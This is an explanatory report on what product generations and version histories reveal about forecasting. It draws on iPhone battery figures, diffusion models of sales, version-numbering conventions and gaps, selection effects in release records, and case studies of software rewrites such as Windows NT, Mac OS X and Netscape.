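# Successive generations in technology and what version histories show about forecasting

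## What do "generation", "version" and "successor" mean?

Makers of cars, phones, computer programs and AI systems commonly sell their products as a series ordered by number or year. Buyers, journalists and investors tend to read the series as a line of progress, in which the fifth product grew out of the fourth, improved on it about as much as the fourth had improved on the third, and will lead to a sixth of the same kind. This habit is useful because anyone who must decide now whether to wait for next year's product, build a factory around it or write a law about it has little to go on besides the products that already exist. Engineers, economists and historians of technology have collected a fair amount of evidence on how much people can learn about the next product from existing ones. However, everyday vocabulary doesn't distinguish between several different claims about a series.

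Much of the trouble comes from "generation", which has an older, biological sense of parents and offspring. Merriam-Webster defines the technical sense as "a type or class of objects usually developed from an earlier type". The word "usually" allows for exceptions, but the children's definition in Merriam-Webster's *Generation* omits it. In ordinary English, then, calling a product "next generation" suggests that somebody developed it from the last one. That may be true, but the name is not evidence of how people designed the product.

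### The terms, with a phone as the example

A *version* is a release of a product that its maker labels as one in an ordered series. Because the maker chooses the label, a large jump in the numbering need not mean a large change in the product. A *generation* is a group of products that share a technical basis or a level of performance and replace an earlier group with the same function. One generation can contain many versions from many makers. A *successor* is the next version or generation in a series. *Descent* is a narrower relation, in which a product reuses an earlier product's code, design, parts or know-how.

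People use these words loosely, and the number attached to a product depends on what they are counting. Apple's iPhone 17 is a version of the standard iPhone. It connects to fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, as did the iPhone 16 and several versions before it, so several iPhone versions belong to one network generation. MacRumors' *iPhone 16* buying guide makes the same point about 5G but calls the phones "generations". Apple's *iPhone 17* specification page also lists a "second-generation" chip for short-range radio inside the phone.

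To say that a successor is better, we need a *metric*, a measured quantity that tracks performance or cost. The metric here is hours of video playback on one battery charge. 9to5Mac's *iPhone 16 battery life* lists Apple's ratings for four versions of the standard phone. Apple's *iPhone 16 Technical Specifications* confirms the iPhone 16 rating, and Apple's iPhone 17 page gives the rating for a fifth version.

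| Version | Year | Rated video playback (hours) | Forecast from earlier versions (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 13 | 2021 | 19 | – |
| iPhone 14 | 2022 | 20 | – |
| iPhone 15 | 2023 | 20 | 21 |
| iPhone 16 | 2024 | 22 | 20.5 |
| iPhone 17 | 2025 | 30 | 23 |

The last column is an *extrapolation*, a forecast that extends a past trend beyond the data. Each forecast adds the average gain per version so far to the latest value. From the iPhone 13 to the iPhone 16, the rating rose by three hours over three steps, or one hour per version, which puts the iPhone 17 at 23 hours. The column is also a *hindcast*, a test in which a forecaster predicts a past period using only data from before it. The forecast was one hour too high for the iPhone 15, an hour and a half too low for the iPhone 16 and seven hours too low for the iPhone 17.

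Five numbers can't show much, and these are Apple's own "up to" figures, which it warns will vary in practice with many factors. Improvement from one version to the next also has to be measured on a stated metric, and different metrics can give different results. In 9to5Mac's comparison, the audio playback rating was 80 hours for the iPhone 14, 15 and 16, so someone tracking audio would have concluded that battery life had stopped improving just before the video figure went up. By Apple's figures, the iPhone 17's screen has the same pixel density and typical brightness as the iPhone 16's.

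### Three claims that the phrase "next generation" runs together

Someone who predicts the next product from the last few usually relies on three claims at once.

- *Descent:* successors reuse the code, design, parts or know-how of their predecessors.
- *Continuity:* performance on a stated metric improves without departures far above the earlier trend. A departure of that sort is a *discontinuity*, which researchers size by the years of progress at the old rate that it equals.
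- *Prediction:* the series so far supports a reliable forecast of the next member.

If engineers build each product by modifying the last, it doesn't follow that they improve it a little at a time. Even if they do, the next step may not resemble the previous ones. Both inferences are somewhat plausible as rules of thumb, which is why people make them, but simple counter-examples show that neither is valid.

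The first case is a successor that takes nothing from its predecessor yet hardly outperforms it. Suppose a phone maker discards its operating software, hires a new team that never sees the old code, and sells that team's software as the next version, which opens applications three per cent faster. This version has continuity without descent. The example is invented but plausible: a firm may start afresh because the old code has become expensive to maintain or because a licence has run out, and customers may notice almost nothing.

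The iPhone 17 is an example of the opposite mismatch. It looks very much like a modified iPhone 16. Apple's specification pages for both phones list an aluminium body, the same type of OLED display with the same contrast ratio, and the same "Dynamic Island" (the area at the top of the screen that shows alerts). Shared features don't prove that one design came from the other, since two teams can arrive at similar features separately, but reuse is by far the most likely explanation for two phones that one company released a year apart. Yet video playback time rose by eight hours to 30, after an average gain of one hour a year. At the old rate, the series would have reached 30 hours in 2032, so the iPhone 17 arrived about seven years ahead of the trend on this metric. Reusing an old design doesn't limit how much better the new product can be, because changing one component may be enough to improve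 the metric.

A series can also progress smoothly and then stop. Suppose the screen covers 80 per cent of the front of a phone in one version, and 85, 90, 95 and 100 per cent in the next four. Each version descends from the one before, modified only enough to add the same 5 percentage points. Extrapolating to the next version gives 105 per cent, which is impossible. In this case, the limit follows from the definition of the metric. More often, a forecaster does not know where the limit lies, or the series ends for a reason unrelated to the metric, such as the maker dropping the product.

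As this last case shows, a slowdown or a complete halt does not count as a discontinuity, because a discontinuity is a departure *above* the trend. A forecaster who knew that no discontinuity was coming would therefore be safe from predicting far too little, but could still predict far too much. In practice nobody knows whether a discontinuity is coming, because the record shows only that the series has been continuous so far. Predicting the next product requires a further reason to think that whatever kept the series smooth will continue to operate.

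Forecasting does not require that products descend from one another, either. Suppose someone charted the longest battery life of any phone on sale each year, whichever company made it. The record might pass between five firms that share no designs, and the chart might still follow a line closely enough to forecast from, perhaps because all five buy cells from suppliers whose products improve at a steady pace. The forecast would then depend on the steady improvement of battery cells, not on how the phones were related.

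### What counts as one generation

Generations are harder to count than versions, which the maker numbers. The boundaries between generations can be drawn in at least three ways: by the technology inside the products, by the level of performance they reach, or by how customers see them.

Marketing researchers rely on the last of these. They usually define a *technology generation* as a set of brands and models that customers perceive as similar in what they do and how well they do it. A new generation may use a new technology, as digital television did after analogue colour television. It may apply an existing technology in a new way, as colour television did after black and white. Or it may only bring an existing technology to a new level of performance, as successive personal computers did. The function must stay the same. The DVD player counts as a new generation in an old market because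 it did the video recorder's job for people who wanted to watch films at home, whereas television after radio counts as a new market. The new products need not descend from the old ones, so a set that engineers designed from scratch could still be the next generation.

The number of generations depends on where one draws the boundaries. Home video game consoles are customarily counted so that the 16-bit machines of around 1990 are the fourth generation. The first generation had its games fixed in the circuitry, so owners could not add any. The second read games from cartridges, and the third and fourth kept the cartridges and improved performance. Counting only by whether owners can add games gives two generations over the same period. Suppose that performance, by some measure, rose fourfold with each customary generation, or 64-fold overall. The customary count shows steady progress in three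 steps, while the two-generation count shows the same rise as a single 64-fold leap.

Mobile telephony had a public dispute of this kind in 2010, over which technologies deserved the name "4G". The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio standards, had set technical requirements for the fourth generation of mobile networks. In June, GSMA Intelligence's *'4G' technologies do not officially exist* pointed out that no network on the market met an approved standard, although marketing departments were already using the label. In October, ITU (2010) announced that its assessment of six candidate proposals had led to two "true 4G technologies", LTE-Advanced and WirelessMAN-Advanced. This definition by technical standard was strict enough to exclude the existing LTE and WiMax systems from which those two had developed.

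That definition of 4G lasted about six weeks. In a December statement about its radiocommunication seminar, the ITU conceded that the term was "undefined" and might also cover LTE, WiMax and even evolved 3G systems, if they performed substantially better than the first 3G networks. The criterion was now performance rather than technology. IT World Canada's *ITU softens on the definition of 4G mobile* reported that T-Mobile in the United States was selling HSPA+, an upgrade of 3G, as 4G, while Canadian carriers with HSPA+ networks usually called theirs 3G or 3G+. HSPA+ is also a second, better documented case of an old design improving greatly, in this case enough for the ITU to tolerate calling it 4G.

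A forecaster's estimate of how much performance improves per generation depends on who counted the generations, and companies have commercial reasons to count generously. Plotting performance against calendar years avoids this problem, because the dates and measurements stay the same however the products are grouped.

### Forecasts of sales are a different matter

There is a large and fairly successful literature on forecasting successive generations. Its central work is the Norton-Bass model, which Norton and Bass published in 1987 in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*. The model forecasts sales, so it doesn't settle this report's question.

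It builds on an earlier model by Bass of how a single new product spreads. Some people buy on their own initiative and others because earlier buyers influence them; one coefficient, for innovation, governs the former and another, for imitation, the latter. Together they generate an S-shaped curve *F*(*t*), the fraction of potential buyers who have adopted the product by time *t*. For two generations, Michalakelis, Varoutas and Sphicopoulos (2010), in *Innovation diffusion with generation substitution effects*, give the Norton-Bass equations as

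*N*₁(*t*) = *m*₁*F*₁(*t*)[1 − *F*₂(*t* − *τ*)]

*N*₂(*t*) = [*m*₂ + *m*₁*F*₁(*t*)]*F*₂(*t* − *τ*)

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the adoptions of the old and the new generation, *m*₁ is the number of potential buyers of the old one, *m*₂ the number of further buyers whom only the new one attracts, and *τ* the date of the new one's launch. Say that *m*₁ is 100 million and *m*₂ 50 million, and that at some date *F*₁ has reached 0.8 and *F*₂ 0.25. Without a successor the old generation would have 80 million adopters. The new one has taken a quarter of them, which leaves 60 million, and it has also won a quarter of its own 50 million, for a total of 32.5 million.

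The original model assumes that the coefficients of innovation and imitation stay the same from one generation to the next. Michalakelis and colleagues report that Islam and Meade tested this assumption on data for mobile phones in several European countries and for IBM mainframes, and could reject it in most cases. Among later refinements, *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* separates buyers who already own the old generation from those who skip it, and *Modeling Sales of Multigeneration Technology Products* (Lotfi, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) allows for repeat purchases. The outputs are still units in use, adoption rates, sales and revenue.

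None of the symbols in the equations represents what a product can do. A more capable successor may well attract more buyers, which would increase *m*₂, but a lower price or better advertising would too, so one cannot infer battery life, for example, from the number of buyers. Norton and Bass estimated their parameters from part of the sales data and projected shipments for later periods. Estimating *m*₂ this way requires some sales of the new generation, and by then the product is on sale and anyone can measure its performance. Michalakelis and colleagues call the later generation the "descendant" of the earlier one throughout their paper, but by substitution they mean that one innovation replaces another in market share, which can happen even if the two have no parts in common.

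## What does a version history record, and what does it leave out?

A version history is a list of a product's releases, usually with a number and a date for each and often a note of what changed. Most people who predict the next product from the last few work from such a list. The version numbers may follow a written rule, an old habit or a marketing plan, so a reader has to know the convention before drawing conclusions from them.

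### What the numbers encode

Many programmers follow a rule called semantic versioning. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* ties a three-part number, such as 4.7.2, to a program's public application programming interface (API), the set of commands other programs use to interact with it. Developers raise the last part when they fix bugs without affecting the API, the middle part when they change the API without breaking existing uses, and the first part when programs written for the old version may stop working. Users who see a move from 4.7.2 to 5.0.0 therefore know to check their own code, but they can't tell from the number whether the program has improved. Developers would have to raise the first part if they renamed a single command, but not if they made the program ten times faster without changing its API.

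Under calendar versioning, the number comes from the release date. Ubuntu 24.04, a version of the Linux operating system, came out in April 2024. CalVer, the website that codified the practice in 2016, now also cites Apple's "OS 26 family" as an adopter. The difference between two such numbers shows only how much time passed between releases, and it doesn't show even that if the maker switched from another scheme in between. For example, Apple released iOS 26 a year after iOS 18.

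Marketing, the third influence, can operate alongside either rule. CalVer's *Calendar Versioning* calls a version "a dynamic part of a brand" for sellers. A company may want a large number because a rival has one, or a new first digit because customers expect to pay for one.

### An order without a distance

Under all of these conventions, a higher number on a released product nearly always means a later release, but the number alone does not indicate how much later the release came or how much better the product is.

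The Linux operating-system kernel, which Linus Torvalds began in 1991, had been on version 2 since 1996 and version 2.6 since 2003, according to Linux Journal's *Torvalds Christens The Next Linux Kernel Series 3.x*. The release after 2.6.39 was numbered 3.0. In *Linux 3.0-rc1*, the message announcing the first test version, Torvalds (2011) described the big changes as "NOTHING. Absolutely nothing." As usual, two thirds of the changes were to drivers, the code that operates particular devices. He justified the new number by noting that Linux was nearly twenty years old, but said his "real reason" was that he could no longer comfortably count as high as 40. Another developer, Wysocki (2011), replied that there was one API change, of interest to about ten people. Anyone who tracked Linux by its first digit would have seen no progress for fifteen years and then a large advance, although Torvalds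 called 3.0 a fairly normal release.

The version numbers of TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting program, converge on π. In *The future of TEX and METAFONT*, Knuth (1990) announced that he had finished work on the program, then at version 3.1, and would from then on correct only extremely serious bugs. Each correction would add a digit (3.14, 3.141, 3.1415). The version numbers of METAFONT, his companion program for designing fonts, would converge on *e* in the same way. At Knuth's death, TeX's version number will become exactly π, and any remaining bugs will stay permanently as "features".

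TeX's version number gains a digit of pi with each release, and by 2021 it had reached 3.141592653. The size of each increase doesn't measure how much the program changed. If it did, 3.14 would have brought forty times as much change as 3.141. Anyone can predict that the next number will be 3.1415926535 without knowing when Knuth will release it or which bugs he will fix. The scheme does convey one piece of information, which is Knuth's promise not to add features.

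Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, took six years to reach version 4, according to Softpedia (2011), or about 78 weeks per whole number. Mozilla's *Every Six Weeks* (2011) then explained that a new version would usually appear every six weeks, which made the numbers climb thirteen times as fast. The aim, according to Mozilla's *Firefox in 2011 Firefox plans for 2012* (2012), was to deliver features and fixes as they became ready, where users had previously waited up to a year. Nobody at Mozilla claimed that the browser was improving thirteen times as fast. Mozilla's *Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle* (2019) announced that the interval would shrink from between six and eight weeks to four, which sped up the numbering again.

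In 2011, Mozilla described a process in which each version of Firefox had six weeks of development followed by twelve weeks of testing, so a version took eighteen weeks to make even though releases were six weeks apart. Developers started on the next version as soon as the last one entered testing. By the time a version reached the public, they had finished the main development of the next two, which would contain its code but could be influenced little by the public's experience of using it.

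Some at Mozilla concluded that the version number no longer mattered to ordinary users. In August 2011 Asa Dotzler proposed, in *Move the version number from the Firefox -> Help -> About window*, that the window should just tell people whether they had the latest release. Many people who supported users or wrote add-ons objected, because they needed to know exactly which Firefox was on a given machine. The proposal was closed as invalid. The objectors wanted an identifier, and a version number identifies a release regardless of how much the software changed.

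### Missing numbers

Some sequences have gaps. It is tempting to treat each gap as a failed product, but only some of them are.

PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, went from version 5 to version 7. The developers began a version 6 in 2005 but abandoned it in 2010 because of difficulties with Unicode, the standard for encoding the world's writing systems. In 2014 they voted on what to call the next major version, and PHP's *Name of Next Release of PHP* sets out both cases. Supporters of "PHP 7" argued that books and conference talks had already described a quite different PHP 6. Supporters of "PHP 6" replied that six comes after five and that new material would soon displace the old. The vote was 58 to 24 for PHP 7. It affected only the name, since PHP's proposal for the new code stated that the same code would be called 6 or 7 depending on the result. The winning side also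 claimed that the two projects would share "absolutely nothing", which seems too strong, because the same document records that most of the abandoned version's features, Unicode aside, had already gone into PHP 5.3 or 5.4.

ECMAScript, the official standard for the JavaScript language, has no fourth edition. The third appeared in December 1999. In August 2008, Eich wrote in *ECMAScript Harmony* that the committee had been split for over a year, with some members favouring a major fourth edition and others a modest revision called 3.1. The settlement put the modest revision first and permanently ruled out several parts of the larger plan, including packages and namespaces, which group names in a program. Other ideas, such as classes, were kept in a reduced form for later editions. The revision became the fifth edition, in which Ecma International, the standards body, explains that the number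 4 was "reserved but not used". Meanwhile, other companies had built some of the early proposals into their products, including ActionScript.

In both of these cases people did years of work under the missing number and then gave up. IPv5 has a different history. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IP) has carried most internet traffic for decades, and its designated replacement is version 6. Number 5 belonged to ST2, an experimental protocol for live sound and video. According to ARIN's *IPv4, IPv6 … What Happened to All the Other Numbers?* (2022), ST2 was meant to run beside IPv4 rather than replace it, carrying real-time data while IPv4 carried ordinary data.

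The IP version numbers after 5 don't form a series or even give an order, since version 9 competed with version 6 and lost. In *IP versions explained*, the engineer who specified SIP, the proposal that grew into IPv6, recalls that he asked for a number to use in prototypes and received 6 because it was the next one free. Jon Postel, the official in charge, gave 7, 8 and 9 to three rival proposals at the same time so as not to appear to favour SIP. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the standards, retired 5, 8 and 9 together in *Moving IP versions 5, 8, and 9 to Historic*.

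Other gaps have no work behind them. Slackware, another version of Linux, went from 4.0 to 7.0 in 1999. Its maintainer, Patrick Volkerding, explained that competitors had inflated their numbers and that users kept asking why his was not at 6 as well. Microsoft followed Windows 8.1 with Windows 10, and its executives suggested that the new system was too different to be called 9. A popular alternative story is that older programs looked for the text "Windows 9" to detect Windows 95 and 98 and would have been confused, but Microsoft has not confirmed it. The PHP document lists further cases: MariaDB, a database, jumped to 10.0 to avoid confusion, and Java went from 1.4 to 5.0 because its numbering system changed. (Netscape's missing version 5 has a longer story, which belongs with the question of rewriting software from scratch.)

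So a gap in the version numbers may mean nothing. Assuming that an unbroken sequence means no project was cancelled is probably a more serious error, because cancelled projects usually leave no gap. Apple gave the number it had intended for its abandoned Copland system to another release, and Microsoft's restart of the Longhorn project, which became Windows Vista, left the Windows sequence intact. PHP came fairly close to having an unbroken sequence too. If eighteen of the 58 had voted the other way, its versions would run 5, 6, 7, with no trace of the five years spent on the first PHP 6.

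### A record made up of successes

The general problem is selection. A published history lists what shipped, and makers tend to ship what turned out well. Suppose a company sells version 1 of a program, which scores 50 on a performance test. It makes ten attempts at a better version and releases an attempt only if it scores higher than the version on sale.

| Attempt | Score | Score of version on sale | Result |
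|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 50 | no release |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | version 2 |
| 3 | 52 | 55 | no release |
| 4 | 41 | 55 | no release |
| 5 | 61 | 55 | version 3 |
| 6 | 58 | 61 | no release |
| 7 | 60 | 61 | no release |
| 8 | 66 | 61 | version 4 |
| 9 | 49 | 66 | no release |
| 10 | 72 | 66 | version 5 |

The published scores are 50, 55, 61, 66 and 72. They rise by five or six points each time, which makes the process look steady and well understood, but the release rule alone guarantees that they rise. Inside the company, six out of ten attempts failed, and the average attempt scored two points below the version it was meant to replace. An outsider who extended the published record would forecast about 77 or 78 for version 6. That might be a fair guess at its score if it appears, but judging by the company's past attempts, the one now under way has only a 40 per cent chance of becoming version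 6.

The scores in a version history would rise even if the developers were learning nothing, provided that they released only attempts that beat every earlier one. With no earlier product to beat, the first attempt becomes version 1. If each score is a random draw from the same range and ties don't occur, the second attempt has a one in two chance of being the best so far, the third one in three, and the *n*th 1/*n*. The expected number of releases from ten attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, each better than the last. A hundred attempts would yield only about 5.2. If attempts come at a steady rate, luck alone will produce longer and longer waits between versions, so a long series at regular intervals is better evidence than rising scores alone that the maker is really improving.

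The rule in the example is simpler than any real company's. Makers also hold back products that perform well, for reasons of cost, law or safety. Some AI models have been held back over safety. The published record then understates what the maker can do. Selection also affects whole product lines. Anyone who collects only histories with at least ten versions will miss products whose makers dropped them after the second version because they had stopped improving or selling.

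When software is released on a schedule, developers choose which pieces of work to include rather than whether to release a version. Linux and Firefox both work this way, so even a disappointing six weeks produces a version. Mozilla's *Rapidity* (2011) reports that engineers who were unsure of a piece of work would now remove it and wait for the next release. As a result, the sequence of Firefox versions has hardly any gaps, but it doesn't show features that developers withdrew and never finished.

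### What can still be read from a version history

Release dates are usually reliable, and the intervals between them can be informative when the maker doesn't release on a schedule. ECMAScript's first three editions came out in June 1997, June 1998 and December 1999, and the fifth in December 2009. Even if the committee had called that one the fourth, an outsider could have inferred from the ten-year wait, after intervals of twelve and eighteen months, that something had gone wrong. Release notes also help show how much changed. The second and third editions each raised the number by one, but Ecma International describes the changes in the second as editorial, while the third added regular expressions (a notation for searching text) and a way of handling errors.

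If developers follow semantic versioning, the version history shows when and how often they broke compatibility. This helps anyone budgeting for upgrades, although the history misses any breaks the developers didn't notice.

Performance has to be measured separately, by testing every version on the same task under the same conditions. PHP's developers reported that their new code ran real applications such as WordPress between 20 and 110 per cent faster. The figure is their own, and the wide range shows how much the gain depends on the application, but it gives some idea of the size of the improvement, which a vote on whether to number the version "6" or "7" could not. Software suits this kind of test because old versions can often still run years later on the same machine as new ones. Failed attempts are harder to obtain. Outsiders know as much as they do about PHP 6 and the fourth edition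 of ECMAScript because the developers argued about them on public mailing lists, and companies seldom publish such discussions.

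## Are new versions of software built from the old ones?

Programmers can copy code exactly and often leave records of what they copied, so software is a good place to check whether new versions descend from old ones. The order of releases is a poor guide to descent. Windows XP replaced Windows Me on home computers and Netscape 6 replaced Netscape 4, but the engineers didn't build either successor from the code of the product it replaced. A successor can also inherit things other than code, since a program with none of the old code may still open the old files, run the same add-ons, or keep the same users.

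### Windows changed ancestors

Microsoft formed the Windows NT team in November 1988, according to USENIX's *History of NT*, a slide by Mark Lucovsky, one of NT's engineers. Six of the original members came from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a minicomputer maker, and one came from Microsoft. They wrote "all new code" on an 18-month schedule and finished three years late. Lucovsky explained in ITPro Today's *SuperSite Flashback* that they had asked themselves how hard an operating system could be and had forgotten some important parts, such as networking.

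Microsoft might have extended MS-DOS, on which Windows then ran, or OS/2, a joint project with IBM that was supposed to replace DOS. Dave Cutler, who led the NT team, explains in *Dave Cutler Talks NT, Cairo, and More (UPDATED)* that OS/2 was a 16-bit system and that its programmers had written much of it in assembler, a low-level language tied to one type of processor. The NT team wanted a system that would run on several types. Lucovsky (2000), in *Windows*, ranks portability, reliability, extensibility and compatibility above raw speed. The engineers began on a different Intel chip and left the ordinary PC processor until late so that PC habits would not shape the design.

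NT carried over mostly external features from earlier systems. Compatibility with DOS and OS/2 programs was one of the original goals, and Lucovsky credits that groundwork with letting the team turn NT into a version of Windows two years into the project. OS/2 Museum reports that Microsoft gave the first release the same number as the Windows already on sale, 3.1, "to avoid confusion". The engineers' experience came largely from DEC, so by the broad definition of descent, which includes know-how, some of NT's important ancestors belonged to another company.

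NT 3.1 needed at least 12 megabytes of memory, which OS/2 Museum judged too much for a mainstream system in 1993. For the next eight years Microsoft sold a home line built on DOS and a business line built on NT. In October 2001 it merged them in Windows XP, which it described as "built on an enhanced Windows 2000 engine" (Microsoft, 2001). Computer History Museum's *What Happened on October 25th* lists XP as the successor to both Windows 2000 and Windows Me, and as the first consumer Windows built on the NT kernel (the central part of the system, which controls memory and hardware).

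XP's core thus comes from the product it replaced in offices, not the one it replaced in homes. Microsoft promised home users better reliability, and at the launch Bill Gates announced "the end of too many PC crashes" (Olavsrud, 2001, *With Fanfare, Microsoft Unleashes XP*). This was a sales pitch, without measurements to support it. XP was a commercial success, with over 400 million copies in use by January 2006 by one analyst's count. But most buyers got XP with a new computer, so the figure is weak evidence of how much better the new core was.

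### Apple bought its next system

Apple had the same problem as Microsoft. The Macintosh system lacked protected memory, which stops one faulty program from corrupting another, and preemptive multitasking, which stops one program from monopolising the processor. Copland, Apple's replacement, was supposed to supply much of this, but according to the Computer History Museum it became so unmanageable that the chief executive, Gil Amelio, had to cancel it. *A Letter from Chief Technical Officer Ellen Hancock on Apple's OS Strategy* (Hancock, 1996) told developers that October that Apple had given up "a monolithic OS release strategy" for smaller releases on a regular schedule.

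Apple could not easily deliver a new kernel through smaller releases, so it also looked outside the company. It compared systems from two companies founded by former Apple executives, Be and Steve Jobs's NeXT, and bought NeXT for $429 million in cash and 1.5 million shares. Avie Tevanian, who ran engineering at NeXT and then software at Apple, describes the contest in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Avadis Tevanian, part 2* (2017). He and Jobs showed Apple's managers a system that had been on the market for years, with games, 3D models and four films running at once. Tevanian was not a neutral witness, and he did not see Be's presentation.

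In January 1997, Apple announced a system called Rhapsody, with a full release to ordinary customers planned for mid-1998 (Apple, 1997). New programs would use NeXT's programming interface, and old ones would run in a separate compartment containing a version of the existing Mac OS. Adobe, Microsoft and other large software companies objected that rewriting their programs for the NeXT interface was too much work. Apple responded with Carbon, an updated version of the old Macintosh interface that ran on the new system.

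Carbon is also an example of old code surviving a replacement. To make Apple's QuickTime video software run on Windows as well as the Macintosh, its engineers had already rewritten a fair amount of the Macintosh interface in portable form. Tevanian's team started from some of that work and added a lot to it. In networking, the team kept the behaviour that users liked but not the code. They replaced AppleTalk, Apple's own system, with the internet standard TCP/IP, and Tevanian told the engineers who complained to make TCP/IP as easy to use as AppleTalk had been.

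When Apple (2000) unveiled Mac OS X, it called the system "a completely new implementation" and promised that most of the 13,000 existing Macintosh programs would run on it unmodified. Both statements are defensible. The implementation was new to the Macintosh, but much of it came from NeXTSTEP, which first went on sale with NeXT's computers in the late 1980s (Fortune, 2016). Someone who knew only Apple's version numbers would have assumed that Mac OS X descended from Mac OS 9.

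Mac OS X went on sale in March 2001, almost three years after the date set for Rhapsody's full release. Reviewers found the first version slow, and Apple focused on speed in a free update that autumn. Mac OS X's effect on sales is hard to separate from that of new hardware. Tevanian credits the iMac and Mac OS X together with ending fears for Apple's survival, and doesn't think the recovery became clear at any single moment.

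### The case against starting again

Netscape is the standard example of a replacement that went badly. It published its web browser's code in 1998. Developers worked on a version 5 based on that code, then abandoned it for a new engine to lay out and display pages. Netscape 6 reached its first public test in April 2000, almost three years after version 4. Joel Spolsky, a programmer who had worked at Microsoft, responded in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000), calling the decision to rewrite "the single worst strategic mistake" a software company can make.

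Spolsky argues that code is harder to read than to write, so programmers who find old code confusing conclude that it is bad, and they are probably wrong. Many of its ugly lines fix faults that took weeks of real use to discover, such as a crash when someone removes a floppy disk while the computer is reading a file from it. Often nobody recorded the reasons for these fixes anywhere else. A team that discards the code loses this knowledge. It also has no particular reason to do better the second time, since many of the original programmers have usually left. Meanwhile, the company has nothing new to sell for two or three years. Spolsky recommends reorganising messy code in small steps and rewriting only the slow parts.

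He offers three more examples. Borland rewrote its Quattro Pro spreadsheet, and the new version surprised people with how few features it had. Borland also bought another company's database program and took so long to turn it into dBase for Windows that Microsoft Access won the market. Microsoft tried to rewrite Word in a project called Pyramid and dropped it, but it still had a product to release because it had kept working on the old code.

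All four of Spolsky's examples are failures, and he doesn't discuss Windows NT, which had been on sale for nearly seven years when he wrote. Netscape's decline also has a competing explanation, which is that Microsoft was giving its own browser away with Windows. Tevanian recalls that in 1997 Apple agreed to make Microsoft's browser the default on the Macintosh too, as part of a deal in which Microsoft invested in Apple. Netscape would probably have lost many users even if version 5 had been on time, though three years without a major release very likely did harm. The new engine outlived the company's browser and became the basis of Firefox, which Spolsky could not have known in 2000.

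The better argument for rewriting is that some faults can't be fixed in small steps. Spolsky assumes that programmers can repair a bad design piece by piece while everything else keeps working, which is reasonable if the fault lies inside the program. But if thousands of other companies' products depend on the fault, as many Macintosh add-ons depended on unrestricted access to memory, even a gradual repair will break them. *Things We Still Do, Twenty Years Onward* (Sprengers, 2022) also concludes that throwing away working software is sometimes right.

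NT and Mac OS X are consistent with Spolsky's point about having something to sell. Microsoft kept selling DOS-based Windows while NT matured, and Apple released Mac OS 8 and 9 during its transition. Apple also avoided much of the risk of new code by buying a system that people had already used for years. The two successes fit a weaker version of his advice fairly well, which is that a company can replace its code if it can afford to maintain the old product for much longer than it expects to.

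The programming language Perl shows that users may stay with an old version if it keeps improving while they wait for the new one. Perl 5, largely a rewrite, appeared in 1994 and could run most programs written for Perl 4. In 2000 Perl's creator, Larry Wall, announced Perl 6, a redesign of the language that users would help with. Its first stable definition came at the end of 2015. Perl 6 kept much of Perl's style and many of its ideas about processing text, but it couldn't directly run ordinary Perl 5 programs, and early releases were slower at many common tasks. Other developers had continued to improve Perl 5, and most users stayed with it. In 2019 the Perl 6 developers renamed their language Raku, confirming that it was a relative of Perl 5 and not its replacement.

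### Continuous descent, and a restart that kept it

In the Linux kernel, by contrast, every release since Torvalds's first has come from modifying an earlier one. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, agrees with most of Spolsky's advice and cites the kernel developers, who tend to turn old code into new through a series of small changes. Any particular piece can still be replaced. The developers replaced the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, in 2007 and again in 2023, while keeping the rest of the kernel. After enough such replacements, a release may share few lines with much earlier ones, even though each step was modest.

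Longhorn, the project that became Windows Vista, was not another rewrite, though it is easy to mistake for one. *Battling Google, Microsoft Changes How It Builds Software* (Guth, 2005) describes the project from interviews with the people in charge. In July 2004 Jim Allchin, the executive responsible for Windows, told Gates that the new version was "not going to work". About 4,000 engineers were adding code every day, and finding one fault could mean searching thousands of lines by hand. A colleague of Allchin's had his team draw a map of how the parts of Windows fitted together, and it was eight feet tall and eleven feet wide.

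In August Microsoft discarded years of Longhorn code. The engineers restarted from a finished system, which ITPro Today's *Road to Gold* identifies as Windows Server 2003, a newer member of the NT family than XP. Vista therefore descends from NT through a version that most home users never saw, and only partly from the three years of work that Microsoft had publicly described as the next Windows. One part of that work, a new way of searching and organising information called WinFS, became a separate planned add-on, which Microsoft later abandoned.

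The restart came with stricter methods, including automatic tests that rejected faulty code. According to a team member, Microsoft expected tens of thousands of problem reports from the first large public test in July 2005 and received a couple of thousand. That suggests the code was better, although testers might also have found less to try. Vista reached the public in January 2007, more than five years after XP. Although it was built from a sound predecessor, many businesses preferred to keep XP.

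### Lehman's laws

Meir Lehman looked for patterns in how large programs change. He and Laszlo Belady studied IBM's OS/360 operating system, and between 1974 and 1996 Lehman developed eight "laws of software evolution" for programs used in real-world activities. According to the most relevant laws, users become less satisfied with such a program unless developers keep adapting it and adding functions, and it becomes more complex unless somebody works to simplify it. Another law is that a release can usefully add only so much, because developers and users need to stay familiar with the program.

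Lehman's colleague Władysław Turski turned the last two ideas into a formula for size:

*S*ᵢ₊₁ = *S*ᵢ + *E*/*S*ᵢ²

Here *S*ᵢ is the size of release *i*, and *E* is a constant representing the effort put into each release. As the program grows, more of that effort goes into dealing with the existing code. If a program doubles in size, the next release adds a quarter as much as before.

The NT family is a rough test case. The table combines a chart from Vincent Maraia's *The Build Master*, reproduced in *How Many Lines of Code in Windows?* (2005), with Lucovsky's figures for the time the team spent each day repairing faults already in the shared code.

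| Version | Released | Developers | Lines of code (millions) | Repair time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT 3.1 | July 1993 | 200 | 4–5 | 20 minutes |
| NT 3.5 | September 1994 | 300 | 7–8 | 41 minutes |
| NT 3.51 | May 1995 | 450 | 9–10 | 1.2 hours |
| NT 4.0 | July 1996 | 800 | 11–12 | 3.8 hours |
| Windows 2000 | December 1999 | 1,400 | over 29 | 10.2 hours |
| Windows XP | October 2001 | 1,800 | 40 | – |
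| Server 2003 | April 2003 | 2,000 | 50 | – |

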